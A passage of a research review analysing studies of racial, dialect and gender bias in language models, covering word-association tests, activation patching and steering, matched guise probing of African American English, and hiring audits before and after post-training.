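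Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. This standard is reasonable for descriptions, because a Black user who sees "black – grenade" may well find it insulting. It is less useful for predicting how a model will treat a job applicant or a patient, because the input would include the person's name and history, not just a color word.

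Bai and colleagues' results partly support the color symbolism explanation. Their models showed the strongest racial bias with the word "black". The bias with African names was smaller but still in the stereotyped direction, while the finished Llama 3 model leaned the other way. The two studies used different models and different names, and some of Bai and colleagues' names were surnames such as Johnson and Miller, which are weak signs of race. Color symbolism therefore accounts for much of the effect in Llama 3, but the evidence does not show that it accounts for all racial bias on word tests.

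### Looking inside the model

The behavior suggests that the finished model treats "black" as a color unless something in the prompt points to people. To check this, Sun and colleagues examined the internal state of a smaller Llama 3 model, with eight billion parameters, using a method called activation patching. The idea is to copy part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another and see how the answer changes. They did this in four steps:

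1. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. "Something" served only as a placeholder.
2. They ran the model on a word-pairing prompt and saved its internal state at the words "black" and "white" in each layer.
3. They asked the first question again, but replaced the internal state at "something" with a saved one.
4. They measured how much the probabilities of "color" and "race" had changed, averaged the changes over all layers, and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color".

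If the replacement raised the probability of "color" by 10 percentage points and lowered that of "race" by 9, the result would be 0.19. A positive result means that the copied state shifts the model toward answering "color", and a negative one means a shift toward "race".

| Word-pairing prompt | Finished model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "black" and "white", explicitly as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
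| Racially typical names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the finished model, the plain words gave almost exactly the same result as the words explicitly described as colors, and the two followed nearly the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.94. The names gave a strong result in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the finished model represents an ambiguous "black" as a color but can represent race when the context is clear.

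The evidence that post-training caused this is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores near zero as a sign that it represents both meanings. But it also scored near zero with names like "DeShawn", which have no color meaning, so ambiguity can't explain those scores. The base model's answers hardly changed regardless of what the researchers copied in, so the method may not work well on a model that has not learned to answer questions.

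In a second method, the model describes in words what a copied internal state contains. The finished model's descriptions mentioned race 74% less often than the base model's for word-pairing prompts, and 60% less often for the plain questions, where race is more obvious. However, a model that has learned to be careful about race might mention it less in these descriptions even if the concept is just as present in its internal state.

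Sun and colleagues propose that the finished model has learned to avoid biased answers, but does so only when it represents race. When it represents "black" as a color, the learned avoidance does not take effect. They compare this to people who claim not to see race and so fail to notice discrimination.

### Making the model treat "black" as race

If this explanation is right, making the model represent race should reduce the biased pairings. Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, or changing a model's internal state while it runs. They ran the finished eight-billion-parameter model on the phrase "Race: black and white" and saved its internal states at the two color words. Then, as the model processed the word-pairing prompts, they replaced its original states at those words with the saved ones, in ten neighboring layers at a time.

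Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. The drop was largest for weapons (90% to 57.5%) and smallest for guilt (100% to 82.5%). Replacing states in the early layers reduced bias the most. Replacing them after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect, apparently because the model had already assigned a meaning by then.

This is stronger evidence than the patching scores because the researchers changed the representation and the model's behavior changed as a result. It also supports the color explanation. If the model paired "black" with "grenade" because of a prejudice against Black people, steering it toward the racial meaning should have strengthened the link, unless something else counteracted it. But 71.2% of pairings were still biased, so either the steering was incomplete or some of the association does concern race.

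As a second remedy, Sun and colleagues trained the model further on 431 examples written by GPT-4o. In each example, an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" received a reply that treated the words as races. The researchers applied low-rank adaptation to either the first 20 layers or the last 12, then tested the model on the word pairings, the plain questions and BBQ.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Biased pairings | Biased answers to plain questions | Biased BBQ answers | Failed to give a clear answer |
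|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early layers trained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late layers trained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Training the early layers brought the pairings close to the neutral 50% and also reduced bias on the other two tests, though the model left slightly more questions unanswered. Developers often try to reduce bias by making a model less sensitive to race, but this result suggests that making it more sensitive can work better, at least for ambiguous words.

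However, besides showing which meaning to choose, the training examples included hundreds of statements about discrimination against Black people. One reply, for example, mentions "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". These statements could reduce biased answers even if the model still interpreted "black" the same way. A comparison with examples that treat the words as races but never mention discrimination would separate the two effects.

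The smaller model is also an awkward choice for explaining the larger one. Before the extra training, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the plain questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The contrast between unbiased answers and biased pairings therefore comes from the larger model, while the patching, steering and training experiments used the smaller one, which was biased on both.

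### Whether word pairings predict decisions

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, the psychologists Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from this research. They argue that training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer while "leaving the biased association intact to drive its decisions". Lehr part-owns a company that works on removing bias from AI models. Biased results on a word association test are not enough to support their claim, because an association could appear in the test without affecting the model's decisions.

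Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to make decisions. In one test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, and then suggests which of them should lead the workshop on weddings and which the one on management. The decisions showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word pairings did. Models refused to make about 20% of the decisions but refused none of the word tests.

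To link word associations to decisions, researchers had GPT-4 complete a word association test and make a related decision within a single prompt. The odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point increase in the word test score. If a model with a score of 0 made the biased choice half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make it 73% of the time.

This link is probably stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Both tasks were in one prompt, so after putting "management" next to "Ben", GPT-4 may have made its decision to be consistent with that earlier answer. The decisions also closely resemble the word test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The model has to match two people with two topics, and the question gives it no better basis for choosing.

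GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two people directly. It endorsed favorable assignments at similar rates for marginalized groups and others, about 97% and 93%. But it still endorsed unfavorable assignments more often for marginalized groups (85%) than for others (59%).

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to ten models in a medical context. All ten showed biased associations, most strongly for race, with an average score of 0.61. Stronger associations again predicted biased decisions. But some of these decisions are hard to imagine in a hospital. In one, the model chooses which of two surgeons, Jeffery or Anna, should take the "confident" role in an operation and which the "submissive" one. Both adjectives had already appeared in the matching word test. Unlike Apsel and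 Jones, Jia and colleagues found that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias, so its benefit seems to depend on the model.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models on altruism, though not on social groups. Their scores on an association test did not significantly predict how often they chose to help others, with a correlation of 0.22. However, the association test was close to a vocabulary quiz, since it asked models to sort words like "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest". Ten models scored above 0.9, which left little variation for predicting their choices. With so few models, the study could also have missed a moderate link.

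The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) argues in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that biased pairings should not be surprising. Developers want to keep associations that also convey knowledge, and no current method removes only the unwanted ones across every possible prompt. Because there are so many prompts, researchers can always find some that produce a large bias. Hullman suggests giving more weight to tasks people will actually use models for, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the results with human decisions.

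The choice of task matters. *Redirected, Not Removed* gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts across seven kinds of task. It concludes that models counter stereotypes on explicit questions and reproduce them on implicit ones. Its authors work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that standard safety training misses.

The study's own results fit this poorly. In the most explicit task, the model had to choose which of two people from different groups should get something, such as a seat with the village elders. Models refused 16% of these prompts on average, but when they answered, they made the stereotyped choice 98% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotyped choice every time it answered, but only 7% of the time on the study's version of an association test. Four of the seven models stereotyped more on average across the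 explicit tasks than across the implicit ones.

Some prompts in the association test also practically asked for a stereotype. They told models to assign people to jobs "based on common societal perceptions", which makes the stereotyped answer a correct description of what many people think. The results show that a model can look very biased on one task and hardly biased on another. But the study included no models from before post-training, so its results are not evidence that training moved the bias from one kind of task to the other.

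## Dialect prejudice before and after preference training

In a word association test, the prompt contains a group's name or label, so a model can detect what is being tested. Dialect tests avoid this because the text never mentions race. They come from the matched guise technique, which psychologists introduced in 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. In studies of African American English, listeners identified the speakers as Black more often than chance and attached racial stereotypes to them.

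Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models and called it matched guise probing. Their study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, is the main source of the claim that feedback training hides racism. An earlier version, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, has a long supplement of results for individual models.

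### From two sentences to a score

One of their pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard English. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [the text] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. An adjective's association score compares the two probabilities:

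score = average of log(probability after African American English / probability after standard English)

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the adjective with African American English, and a score of zero means dialect makes no difference. How common the adjective is in general doesn't affect the score, because it affects both probabilities equally.

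The scores are averages over nine wordings of the prompt and 2,019 tweets with standard English translations. The researchers also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These tweets are closer to what an employer might find on applicants' social media accounts, but differences in topic can affect the result. The main figures combine both sets.

The translated pairs are imperfect. One mistranslates "finna" ("about to") as "finally", and another replaces a racial slur with "guy", so a model could be reacting to the slur rather than the dialect. But the researchers also tested eight features of the dialect separately, using pairs of short phrases they wrote, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". On average across GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all eight features made stereotyped adjectives more likely. The "be" in "she be drinking" had the strongest effect, and leaving the "s"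 off "she sings" had the weakest.

### Comparison with surveys of people

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF.

They compared the models with a series of surveys known as the Princeton Trilogy. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, researchers gave American college students a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to choose the five that best described various ethnic groups. Another team repeated the survey in 2012. The table shows the top adjectives for African Americans, limited to the 37 that the models could be tested on.

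| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Students, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Students, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, prompt names race | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

In the dialect test, the models' answers agreed most with those of the 1933 students and least with those of the 2012 students. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for agreement with the 1933 survey and 0.23 for agreement with the 2012 survey, on a measure where a perfect match scores 1 and random rankings average 0.16.

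Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the students in the four surveys were asked about a named group, while the models judged the writers of tweets. People judging the same tweets might also have chosen harsher words. When the prompts named race, as the surveys did, every model family except GPT-2 gave more favorable adjectives than the students did in any survey.

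The models might also be biased against any unusual English. To check this, the researchers measured stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus that of the other adjectives. It was 0.097 for the translated African American English tweets and 0.048 for standard English tweets with random errors added. In a separate test with short stories, it was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and close to zero for Indian English.

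The models respond to African American English specifically, but up to half of the effect on tweets could be a reaction to irregular text. Hofmann and colleagues reply that some random errors, such as a missing "is", match features of the dialect. An error found in no dialect, "he am going", had no effect. They ran these checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so it is unclear how far the results apply to models trained with feedback.

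### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, occupations linked more strongly with African American English had lower prestige in a survey of Americans, and the strength of the link accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5 it accounted for only 2% and was not statistically significant, partly because this model strongly linked the dialect with music and entertainment. GPT-3.5 was the only model with feedback training in this analysis, which left out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not reveal enough of its probabilities.

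To test verdicts, the first prompt described a person accused of a crime and quoted one of the tweets as the person's words, and the model chose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In a second prompt, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a sentence of life and one of death. The table shows how often the models chose the harsher outcome for African American English (AAE) and standard English. The first test could not be run on T5 because its vocabulary lacks the two words.

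| Models | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death, AAE | Death, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these figures measure how much dialect matters when a model has no real evidence. Dialect could matter more or less in a case with witnesses and documents.

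GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the largest gaps in convictions, but this does not show that feedback training widened the gaps. Both models are also far larger than the others, and the researchers did not run this test on a version of either model from before feedback training.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

The study's only direct test of feedback training compares GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The test measures stereotype strength and favorability, which is scored by averaging people's ratings of a model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

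| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favorability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

(The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits the negative number in the earlier version.)

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly (p = 0.3 for strength and 0.6 for favorability). The gap in favorability between the overt and covert tests grew from 0.93 to 2.08 entirely because the overt adjectives became more favorable. The covert ones also became slightly more favorable. This test does not support the claim in Hofmann and colleagues' discussion that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice.

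The comparison also does not establish that covert prejudice stayed the same, because each average comes from only nine prompts. The published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a fall of about 16% in covert strength to a rise of about 60%. The favorability result is more informative. Even at the top of its plausible range, the covert improvement would be about 0.55 points, less than half the overt improvement of 1.27. Whatever changed between the two models therefore improved overt answers much more than covert ones.

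Whether feedback was responsible is less certain. The earlier version of the paper states that comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 isolates the effect of feedback training. But OpenAI's method for InstructGPT also included supervised fine-tuning, and the two models may also have differed in their pretraining.

A gap between overt and covert stereotypes can also arise without feedback training. GPT-3 already had one. So did RoBERTa and T5, which never went through feedback training. Their adjectives were more favorable than those in any survey when the prompt named race, and less favorable than those in any survey when it gave only dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognize overt racism and filter some of it out of the pretraining text, but do not notice prejudice against a dialect. They add that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat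 the two dialects equally.

If that is correct, "hiding" is a misleading word for what feedback training does. A model that gets no training about a dialect will keep its prejudice against it, just as it would still get a chemistry fact wrong if no labeler had asked about it.

### Llama and Mistral before and after training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a better-controlled experiment by doing the preference training themselves. They trained separate copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, using DPO, ORPO and RLOO. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt with a reward model. They then ran matched guise probing and averaged the association scores for unfavorable, neutral and favorable adjectives.

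| Version of Llama 3 | Unfavorable | Neutral | Favorable | Unfavorable minus favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Meta's own finished version | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model associated African American English with both very unfavorable and very favorable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. This pattern remained after training with all three methods. Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes as marginal, but the scores for unfavorable adjectives rose by 21% to 72%.

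Part of this rise may not reflect prejudice, since all the scores go up if training makes a model more likely to write any adjective on the list after African American English. The last column removes this effect by subtracting the favorable score from the unfavorable one. By that measure, covert bias grew after DPO and ORPO and barely changed after RLOO. The averages come without margins of error, so the results are better evidence that training failed to reduce covert bias than that it increased it.

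Meta's finished version went through much more post-training, and whether it is less biased than the base model depends on the measure. Its association with unfavorable adjectives was less than half the base model's, but its association with favorable adjectives fell even more, so the difference between the two was slightly larger than in the base model.

Preference training changed overt associations more than covert ones, but it did not reliably make them more favorable. When the prompts named race, the base model's unfavorable score exceeded its favorable score by 0.18. The difference grew to 0.24 after DPO, fell to 0.14 after RLOO and reversed to −0.14 after ORPO, while in Meta's version it was again 0.18. In all the versions, the top five adjectives for African Americans were unfavorable on average. These models therefore did not show the contrast between favorable overt associations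 and unfavorable covert ones that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. However, the overt test is noisy because it relies on a handful of labels such as "Black" and "Caucasian".

In another run, the researchers put Llama 3 through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples before DPO. The average covert score on the translated tweets then changed by 0.053, compared with 0.175 without the fine-tuning, and the average overt score changed by 0.032, compared with 0.365. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes biases harder to change. But some of the difference could be because the run with fine-tuning also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and batches twice as large, so DPO made about half as many updates.

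### Whether the data could have taught the lesson

Standard preference pairs, including Anthropic's, never compare a model's answers to two writers who say the same thing in different dialects. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that there was no reason to expect such data to remove covert bias completely. Training on two other preference datasets, one of them about safety, produced much the same pattern.

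They also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons into African American English. But it translated the prompt and both answers, so the reason for preferring one answer over the other stayed the same. The training gave the model more exposure to the dialect without teaching it to treat the dialect's speakers equally. Scores for most adjectives and occupations, including unflattering ones, shifted toward African American English.

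A preference pair could be designed to teach a model not to stereotype people who write in African American English. The prompt might ask what the writer of a tweet in that dialect is like. The preferred answer would be the description the model gives when the same tweet is in standard English, and the rejected answer would be a stereotyped description. None of the datasets in the experiment was built this way.

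Some of the training may also have failed to teach the models the preferences in the data. The researchers had two reward models score 1,000 answers from each version. DPO raised both scores for Llama 3, but ORPO and RLOO hardly changed one score and lowered the other. DPO also slightly lowered both scores for Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters. Mistral's covert associations hardly changed, but if it did not learn the preferences, its results are weak evidence about what learning them would do.

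The experiment therefore shows that training on ordinary preference data, at this scale, does not remove dialect prejudice as a side effect. It does not establish what training on preference data about dialect could do.

### Judging both dialects side by side

Matched guise probing shows a model one text at a time, whereas an employer who uses a model to rank applicants may put several applicants in one prompt. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

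When the models rated the tweets separately, they gave standard English better ratings on nearly every trait. The researchers expressed the gaps as Cohen's d, here the average difference within a pair divided by the spread of those differences. Across the three models, d ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness and was below 0.2 for determination.

Putting both tweets in one prompt increased the bias. In DeepSeek-V3, the number of traits with a d above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11, and the average d rose by about 52%. The gaps also grew on most traits in the other two models. In other versions of Llama, however, side-by-side ratings did not consistently increase the bias.

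When a model has to rate two tweets with the same meaning together, the format may prompt it to rate them differently, and the tweets differ only in dialect. Real job applicants also differ in what they say, so dialect has less influence on the ratings and the increase might be smaller in practice. A developer who tests only one text at a time could still miss it.

Kondapally and colleagues then told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini in side-by-side ratings, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama in separate ratings. The researchers present their result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave more favorable answers when the prompt named the group.

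Hofmann and colleagues asked about people of a named race, while Kondapally and colleagues asked about tweets labeled with a dialect. A model could learn to avoid insulting Black people and still rate a tweet as less articulate because it is labeled as African American English. That would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that a model's learned caution seemed to work only when the model interpreted the word "black" as a race. Caution about race may likewise not extend to the name of a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues report that all three models they tested had gone through post-training, but they did not compare them with earlier versions, so the study cannot show what that training changed.

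### Training on matched pairs

The same researchers tried to train Llama 3.1 directly to give both tweets in a pair the same rating. The target was the rating the model had given the standard English tweet on its own. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, and trained on 80% of the pairs, or about 1,600.

After preference training, d fell for about half of the traits in separate ratings, including laziness and incoherence, but rose for others, including intelligence and rudeness. In side-by-side ratings, which the training had not covered, d fell for four traits and rose for eight. An instruction to rate fairly also reduced bias in many cases, sometimes by more than the training did, but its effect varied more with the wording and from run to run.

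Some of the increases may come from the way d is calculated. It is the average difference divided by the spread, so it can rise even when the average difference falls. Suppose the ratings in a pair first differ by 0.3 points on average, with a spread of 0.9, which gives a d of 0.33. After training, four-fifths of the pairs get equal ratings, and in the rest the standard English tweet is one point ahead. The average difference has fallen to 0.2, but the spread has fallen to 0.4, so d has risen to 0.5. A developer would need the average differences as well as d to tell whether training had made the bias worse.

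Matched pairs contain the comparison that ordinary preference data lack, but results with them were mixed, so the right kind of data may not be enough. However, these results come from one small model and a small set of tweets, and none of these studies used matched pairs in preference training.

### Correcting the user's dialect

A model can also disadvantage speakers of a dialect by steering their writing toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this in six instruction-trained models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using 17,479 tweets and their standard English translations. Each model received the beginning of a tweet and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

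Standard English endings were more predictable on average for all six models, even after a beginning in African American English. This is only weak evidence that the models favor correcting the dialect, since standard wording is more common in most text and would be easier to predict anyway. A more direct test had the models choose which ending continued the text better. Most still chose standard English, but Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time, and a DeepSeek model was close to 50%.

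Dialect also changed whether the models labeled a tweet's mood as positive, negative or neutral. Each model labeled every tweet in both dialects. To rule out bad translations, the researchers translated the standard version back into African American English and kept only tweets whose label was then the same as the original's. Among those tweets, Gemma 3 gave the standard version a different label for 13%, and Llama 3.1 for 48%.

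The proposed remedy is steering, which Sun and colleagues also used on Llama 3. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of beginnings and averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two dialects. This gave them a direction from standard English toward African American English. They then had to decide where in the model to apply it:

1. They added random noise to the model's representation of the dialect words.
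2. They restored the original internal state in one layer at a time and checked how the model's preference between the endings changed.
3. They chose the four layers where restoring the state did most to favor the matching dialect, and added the direction there.

When new tweets began in African American English, models matched the dialect 30% to 44% of the time without steering and 50% to 66% of the time with it. Steering changed their choices after standard English beginnings by at most three percentage points and hardly affected their scores on general knowledge and arithmetic. Low-rank adaptation on matching text helped about half as much. The exact rates are uncertain, because unsteered Gemma 3 matched the dialect 43% of the time in this test but 63% in the first one.

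Three native speakers on the research team also compared continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in about 10%. A developer might still not want to leave steering on all the time, because Black users in research cited by the study wanted to choose when a model uses African American English.

Steering makes a model more willing to write in the dialect, but the researchers did not test whether it changes the model's opinion of people who speak it. A steered model might write "Imma stay in my room" and still recommend someone who talks that way for a job as a cook. They also tested no base models, so the study can't show whether preference training created the preference for standard English. It could have done so through reward models that favor standard English.

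None of these four studies tested a Claude or Gemini model, or a current OpenAI flagship model. The most recent OpenAI model they covered was GPT-4.0-mini. The original form of matched guise probing is hard to apply to such models because it needs the probabilities of many possible next words, which companies often do not release. Kondapally and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for ratings instead.

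## Hiring decisions and the reversal of bias

Dialect tests mostly measure what a model predicts about a stranger's character. Employers use models for the narrower task of deciding whom to interview. Several large audits indicate that, for race and gender, post-training changes these decisions as well as how models talk about groups.

The audits copy a method that economists use on human employers. Researchers send out applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count callbacks, meaning invitations to a phone screen or interview. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically Black names.

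### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this experiment on 14 models. They took about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no".

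GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favored Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine gaps were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. For gender, GPT-3.5 was the only one of 13 models to favor men, and ten of the other twelve favored women. The table shows six of the models.

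| Model | Race gap in callbacks (points) | Gender gap in callbacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | not significant | not significant |

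GPT-5.4-mini had no overall gap, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5.4-mini favored the White name in 871 of those pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly canceled out. They could come from the model's reactions to particular names or from small random variations in its output. An individual applicant may still lose an interview because of a name.

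The idea that bias reversed between model generations rests on one old model, GPT-3.5, and the direction of its bias seems to depend on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. GPT-3.5 had also been through feedback training, so comparing it with later models does not compare models with and without that training. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but newer models also differ in size and pretraining data.

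### The same models before and after post-training

A better test compares a finished model with its own pretrained version. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this for ten pairs of Llama, Qwen and Olmo models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), as part of an audit of 29 models. For each of 177 US occupations, they generated 100 candidates from public labor statistics, with known education, experience, grades and skills. Every résumé also stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they had a disability. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times.

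The two candidates differed in both qualifications and demographics, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature counted. The regression has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Each feature adds a fixed weight to a candidate's score, and the difference between the two scores sets the odds. In the 20 finished models, being a woman added 0.119 to the score, so a woman would beat an otherwise identical man 53% of the time. A Black candidate would beat an otherwise identical White one 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate an otherwise identical non-disabled one 48% of the time. All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, but the direction for disability varied from model to model.

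Across the ten matched pairs, post-training raised the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. It therefore changed the decisions themselves as well as the wording around them. But the pretrained models already slightly favored women and Black candidates, so in this study post-training strengthened an existing preference. "Reversal" here means that this preference runs opposite to that of human employers.

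### Whether post-training "amplifies" demographics

The study's title says that alignment amplifies the role of race, gender and disability, but the pretrained models hardly responded to anything on the résumés and chose almost at random. Post-training also raised the weights on the five qualifications, by 235% to 352%.

As with Llama 3's word pairings, part of this may only mean that the finished models follow instructions better. A model that stops choosing at random will show larger weights on every factor, including race and gender, even if how it evaluates the candidates has not changed.

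One way to allow for this is to express each demographic weight in years of education. The table does so for the matched pairs, using the regression weights that Wang and colleagues report.

| Compared with an otherwise identical candidate | Odds before | Odds after | Worth in years of education, before | Worth in years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 2.6% higher | 13.5% higher | +1.2 | +1.3 |
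| Black against White | 1.9% higher | 10.1% higher | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 3.4% lower | 8.3% lower | −1.6 | −0.9 |

By this measure, the disability penalty shrank by almost half, and the advantages of women and Black candidates grew a little. Relative to each of the five qualifications, the disability penalty fell by 25% to 44%, and the two advantages rose by roughly 10% to 50%. The two increases in the table are well within the margin of error, but the increases relative to grades and technical skills are larger.

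Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they measure different things. A disabled candidate competing with an equally qualified candidate who is not disabled is worse off after post-training, because the model responds to the disability more reliably. But about one extra year of education now makes up for the penalty, compared with more than a year and a half before post-training. "Amplifies" is accurate for the first comparison but misleading for the second. For women and Black candidates it is accurate for both, though most of the fivefold increase probably comes from the models becoming more sensitive to résumés in general.

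Candidates with no work experience fared worse. Their résumés also lacked skill descriptions, which appeared under each job. For these candidates, the post-training weight for being a woman fell from about 0.15 to 0.08, and the weight for being Black fell from 0.12 to 0.06. The disability penalty roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17. Economists have found that human employers, too, often assume the worst about marginalized groups when they lack information.

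### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues used a review of 169 hiring experiments from several countries as their human benchmark. Employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, disabled applicants 41% fewer than others, and women 4% more than men. The corresponding figures for the finished models were 9% more for Black candidates, 6% fewer for disabled candidates and 13% more for women.

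These numbers are only roughly comparable. In most experiments on race, employers infer it from a name, whereas these models read it in a labeled box and had to pick one of two people. The human figure also varies. A large 2022 experiment with big American companies found a racial gap of about 9%, compared with 32% here.

Gao and colleagues used names, which makes their audit more like the human experiments. They point out that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeds the 1.6 points in the 2022 experiment. But GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, so White names got only about 2% more callbacks than Black names. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back so few people that a gap of about 3 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names.

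Tests that use fictitious applicants with identical records also leave out much of what happens to real applicants, whose schools, neighborhoods and work histories differ by race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used screening algorithms from one vendor. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm's results met the US legal standard for adverse impact on Black applicants. This shows why a chatbot that favors Black names on identical résumés could still reject more Black applicants in practice, although the study did not audit general-purpose language models.

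### Training data and internal states

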